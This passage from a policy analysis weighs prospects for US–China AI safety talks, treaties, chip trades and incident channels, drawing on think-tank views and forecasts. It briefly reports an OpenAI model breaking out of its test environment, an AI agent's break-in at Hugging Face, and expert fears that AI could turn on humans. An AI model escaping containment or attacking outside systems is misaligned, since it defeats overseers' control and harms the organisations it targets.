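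These remarks are compatible with an incident channel, which would not restrict AI development. They are strong evidence against an agreement to limit development while Trump is in office, though his administration has changed course on AI before. In June, it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's new models ten days after ruling out mandatory licensing.

The talks also started later than Bessent had suggested. After the May summit, he said they could begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. They began after about 18 weeks. In June, Asia Society expected a serious process to take at least one to two years, because neither government yet had the institutions for it. If counted from the New York talks, such a process would end in September 2027 at the earliest, and quite possibly in the last months of Trump's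 term.

### Should the two countries aim for an agreement at all?

Many American supporters of talks do not want a treaty to be the immediate goal. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, describes an alternative called "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus.

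He still thinks the two sides should exchange some safety techniques. His rough rule is that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even an adversary to use it. The talks would also show each side how well the other understands the problem. An official can claim to take a risk "very seriously", but a detailed conversation soon reveals whether anyone has worked on a test for it. Evidence of such work would not prove that the government will act, but it is better than assuming the worst.

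MacCarthy and Schonander at Brookings adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action and would not aim for shared norms at first. They accept that "red lines" might come later, once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Singer favors the same modest format but would limit the talks to the most extreme risks. He calls a grand bargain to end the wider competition in AI "neither realistic nor desirable".

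Prescott thinks the leaders should have done much more at their September summit. That week, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment. Trump invited AI executives to a state dinner with Xi but did not use the occasion to negotiate safeguards. Prescott warns that people will remember the summit as a fatal blunder if a worse incident comes before governments act.

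Prescott also doubted that the promised hotline was significant. He thought it might mean only that Bessent and China's vice premier would answer each other's calls, and he cited a *WIRED* report that China had not explicitly agreed to it. The Chinese text of 26 September includes the channel, which resolves the doubt about China's agreement. Doubt about the channel's significance was still reasonable in December, because neither government had published how it would work.

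The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development. Plan A goes further and calls for a verified limit. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate, given in an interview recorded in July 2026, is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions. If he is right, an agreement to exchange testing methods would not be nearly enough.

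These analysts disagree about timing as much as about China. Sheehan concedes that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. Kokotajlo expects the technology to develop so fast that they would have very little time to adapt.

Kokotajlo's model for an agreement is the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff planned together every day despite deep distrust. He envisions hundreds of officials in Washington and Beijing in constant contact about AI, rather than two leaders simply signing a treaty. The comparison shows that rivals can work closely together, but that cooperation began after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, and the two governments today have no such proof of a common enemy.

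### The case against trusting Beijing

Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper written before the September summit, advised American officials to doubt that any safeguard they could not enforce or verify would constrain China. Harding wanted to judge the summit by whether China kept earlier promises. By that standard, the May deals looked poor. China's promised soybean purchases had picked up only in the preceding weeks, and press reports in July described a sale of Boeing aircraft as "falling apart". Soybean and aircraft purchases are easy to check, so slow delivery on them is a bad sign for promises that are harder to check.

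In *AI Safety*, a Center for European Policy Analysis article published just before the summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) also predicted little agreement.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire makes the most detailed case for doubting that an agreement is likely. He led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. Before the May summit, he wrote that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI and believed it could catch up. He argued that Beijing therefore worried more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and valued safety talks mainly as a way to get chips. He thinks China is extremely unlikely to accept a real constraint under these conditions, and unlikely to comply if it did.

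McGuire would still talk to China, but only about safety, and he would tighten export controls at the same time. He estimates that much stricter controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks this would frighten Beijing into seeing the value of a deal that put even modest limits on American AI.

Semafor noted after the May summit that opinion on the talks does not follow party lines. McGuire, who served a Democratic president, agrees with the Heritage Foundation about chips. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall argued to conservative readers that Trump could reach a deal on the most dangerous uses of AI while keeping export controls tight.

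### What Chinese experts want

Chinese experts who write about the talks also have modest hopes. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, calls a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic. In her September article, she describes the obstacles as more political than technical, since Chinese and American scientists already discuss most of the subjects. She criticises Washington for seeking talks about shared risks while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for seeking serious technical talks without publishing an agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the subjects.

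Xiao thinks the two governments could most easily show goodwill on subjects far from weapons, such as protecting children and helping workers whose jobs AI changes. She also points to the July break-in at Hugging Face, where an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain OpenAI's agent. That help didn't require an agreement between governments, because anyone can download the model.

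AI Safety in China surveyed other Chinese commentary from around the May summit. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed rules for controlling risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants to look for red lines both sides can accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incident reports and model testing, but only if they are reciprocal. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had defined.

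An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected think tank, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system of rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects other Chinese statements about extreme risks, including a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction.

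These writings show that people close to Chinese policy take the dangers seriously, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a limit. Concordia AI notes that the experts do not speak for the government, and MIRI chose its examples to support the international limit it proposes. Many of the articles also appeared around a summit at which Xi endorsed dialogue, when Chinese sceptics had good reason to keep quiet.

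China was also building an alternative to American leadership. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July. The United States had its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories and focused on supply chains for chips and minerals. Having their own partners gives both governments less need to agree on rules with each other.

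### Would a trade of chips for safety work?

A trade of American chips for Chinese safety promises would at least give each side something it values. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. It predicts step-by-step consultations on particular chips rather than a single broad relaxation of restrictions.

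Trump has not always ruled out discussing chip controls. On his way home from Beijing in May, he first said they "didn't come up", then said they had and that "something could happen on that".

American analysts with otherwise different views join Singer in opposing the trade. McGuire argues that it would help China catch up and then leave the United States hoping that China kept its word. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes years of sustained effort as models change, and that a government doing this only as a concession to the United States would do it half-heartedly. He would walk away from talks if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips.

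Sheehan's objection is convincing for research and testing, where an unwilling partner can cooperate just for show, but weaker for precautions that the other side can observe. If China promised not to release the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability, the United States could soon see whether Chinese companies had published such a model. China's reason for keeping the promise, whether safety or a desire for chips, would matter much less.

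The terms of sale would also cause problems, because Washington would want to be able to stop deliveries if China broke the agreement. Fudan University says that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on a supply it considers unstable or insecure. The university reports that around ten Chinese companies had American approval in May to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, and that Nvidia had delivered none. American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing first, which raised Chinese fears of tampering.

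China's demand for American chips may also be shrinking. Domestic chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. But McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Both figures can be true, since Chinese firms could have a large share of a market that export controls keep small. So China would probably still value the most advanced chips, such as the Blackwell generation, though the December defence bill would forbid their sale.

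### Do past dealings with China justify the pessimism?

#### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

During Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give their companies a commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable. Compliance depended on each government's intent, and neither trusted the other to judge that. If an American company had found Chinese hackers in its network, Washington would have had to show that the Chinese government knew about them and that they meant to help a business, since the pledge did not cover ordinary espionage.

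A promise not to help anyone copy a rival's AI models would have the same weakness, as would a promise that soldiers will always stay "involved" in decisions. The 2015 failure is less relevant to an incident channel, because each side knows whether it has received a warning, although it may never learn about an incident that the other side hides. It is also less relevant to a limit on the number of chips.

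#### The dialogues China suspended in 2022

After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. The climate talks are the most worrying example for AI, because China suspended them even though both countries shared an interest in limiting global warming and the subject had nothing to do with Taiwan.

But China resumed the climate talks that November, and the two presidents agreed to restore high-level military contacts at Woodside a year later. A quarrel over Taiwan would probably interrupt an AI dialogue without ending it. Months of silence would do little harm to an exchange on testing methods, but could be disastrous for an incident channel, which the two sides would need most during a quarrel.

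#### Negotiating from behind

China has refused to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons while its arsenal is smaller than America's. Kimmel thinks China is racing for parity instead, and expects it to approach AI the same way. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say the Soviet Union's concessions weakened it. When Beall mentioned in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

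This history gives little support to McGuire's own plan. He expects China to negotiate more seriously if stricter export controls widen the American lead in AI, but a large American lead in nuclear weapons did not lead China to negotiate. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. He traces some of this to the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, which have made officials wary of a deal that could lock China into second place. Stricter export controls might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

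The likelihood of an agreement also depends on its terms. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An equal ceiling on training runs would therefore restrict American companies more. Beijing would see a ceiling that preserved the present ratio as the containment Friedman described.

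Kokotajlo argues that this conflict could be easier to resolve for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country's own AI systems might attack it, which its missiles are very unlikely to do. A government that believed its AI posed this risk would want a slower race even when it was ahead. Neither government has said publicly that it fears its own AI enough to give up an advantage.

#### A shared fear of criminals and terrorists

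Xiao, Bessent and Kimmel's panel all see misuse by non-state actors as a promising subject for an agreement, since neither government wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that many dangerous abilities are also useful to armies and spies, which makes agreement harder. A model that finds unknown software flaws can help a criminal rob a bank or an intelligence agency break into a foreign ministry. A very persuasive model could help an agency recruit informants.

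Each government would therefore want to keep these abilities from everyone else. The two governments could probably agree that companies should screen customers or that laboratories should secure their models. They would find it much harder to tell each other about the flaws their models had found, because each would be giving up a possible weapon. Agreement looks easier on biology than on hacking, since both countries have renounced biological weapons by treaty, though Singer's warning against sharing specialist knowledge applies there too.

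### What forecasters have estimated

Metaculus is a website that combines its members' predictions into a single probability. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. A related question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about whether both countries will have signed one. The August 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

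| What both countries will have done | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Become party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Become party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not listed |
| Signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed a treaty | August 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

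Signing should be more likely than becoming a party, because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it, as the United States did with SALT II. Neither question requires a bilateral treaty, so a UN convention that set up weak monitoring of AI might count if both countries joined. An incident channel probably would not count, because it would not control or monitor AI development.

Most of the decline on the first question can be explained by the passage of time, because forecasts for a fixed date should fall as time passes without a treaty. If the chance of a treaty is the same every month, a forecast *P* made with *T* months left becomes 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*t*/*T*) when *t* months are left. The 20% forecast of October 2024, with about 63 months to go before January 2030, would have fallen to 17% by August 2025, and the actual forecast was 16%. On the signing question, the same calculation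 gives a fall from 35% to 32%, but the forecast fell to 26%. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about signing, or the difference may come from a few new people, since only 19 had answered that question by January 2025 and 26 by August.

These figures are too old to describe opinion in December 2026. Carrying the 16% forward by the same formula gives about 11%, but that doesn't account for later events. The two governments have announced a dialogue, AI agents have attacked an outside company, and models have become far more capable. Trump has also spoken firmly against controlling AI. Given these changes, a forecaster could reasonably raise or lower the estimate.

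Limits on weapons looked even less likely. In October 2025, 48 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 (Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021)). However, a cap or a rule about human control would restrict the armed forces less than a ban.

Plan A puts the chance of its plan "or something like it" at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. This range overlaps with the Metaculus figure but applies to a far more demanding outcome, a verified agreement to slow down AI. The estimate has no stated deadline, although the deal comes in 2029 in Plan A's scenario. Plan A is therefore more optimistic than the Metaculus forecasters appear to have been. It expects AI to alarm governments much sooner than most people do. It also advocates the plan, which could influence its estimate.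 Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead.

### Why the odds depend on the kind of agreement

Presidents can produce a statement at a single meeting. American and Chinese presidents met six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and at four of those meetings both governments confirmed some commitment on AI, if only to hold talks. None of the six meetings produced a binding agreement. Given this record, another statement at the G20 summit in Miami would not be surprising.

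| | Statement | Binding incident agreement | Verified limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| American approval | President | President | Almost certainly Congress |
| Chinese approval | Party leadership | Probably the State Council | Almost certainly the Standing Committee |
| What each side gives up | Very little | Some secrecy about accidents | Possible gains from faster development |
| Need for verification | None | Low | High, with equipment still in development |

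A binding incident agreement would face few legal obstacles in either country. It is less likely than a statement mainly because neither government has much reason to make it legally binding. An incident channel would work equally well as a political commitment, which officials could change more easily. The lack of a binding agreement in a few years would therefore not show that cooperation had failed.

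A limit on development requires many more conditions to be met. Both leaders must fear the technology more than they fear losing the race. They must agree on a ceiling despite their countries' unequal computing power, engineers must finish the monitoring equipment, and Congress must pass a law. If, for illustration, each of these four conditions independently had a 60% chance, the chance of all four would be about 13% (0.6⁴). A limit can therefore be unlikely even when each condition is plausible.

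A serious accident could make all of these conditions more likely at once, so they are not really independent. McGuire points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons before the Cuban missile crisis. Nine months after it, the two countries had signed the hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He thinks that China's leaders lack a similar experience and that waiting for one is irresponsible.

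Two months after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the two governments announced an incident channel but no limit on AI development. Even the Cuban missile crisis led to a ceiling on missile launchers only in 1972, almost ten years later. A comparable shock involving AI might bring a working incident channel within months, but a limit on development could still be years away.
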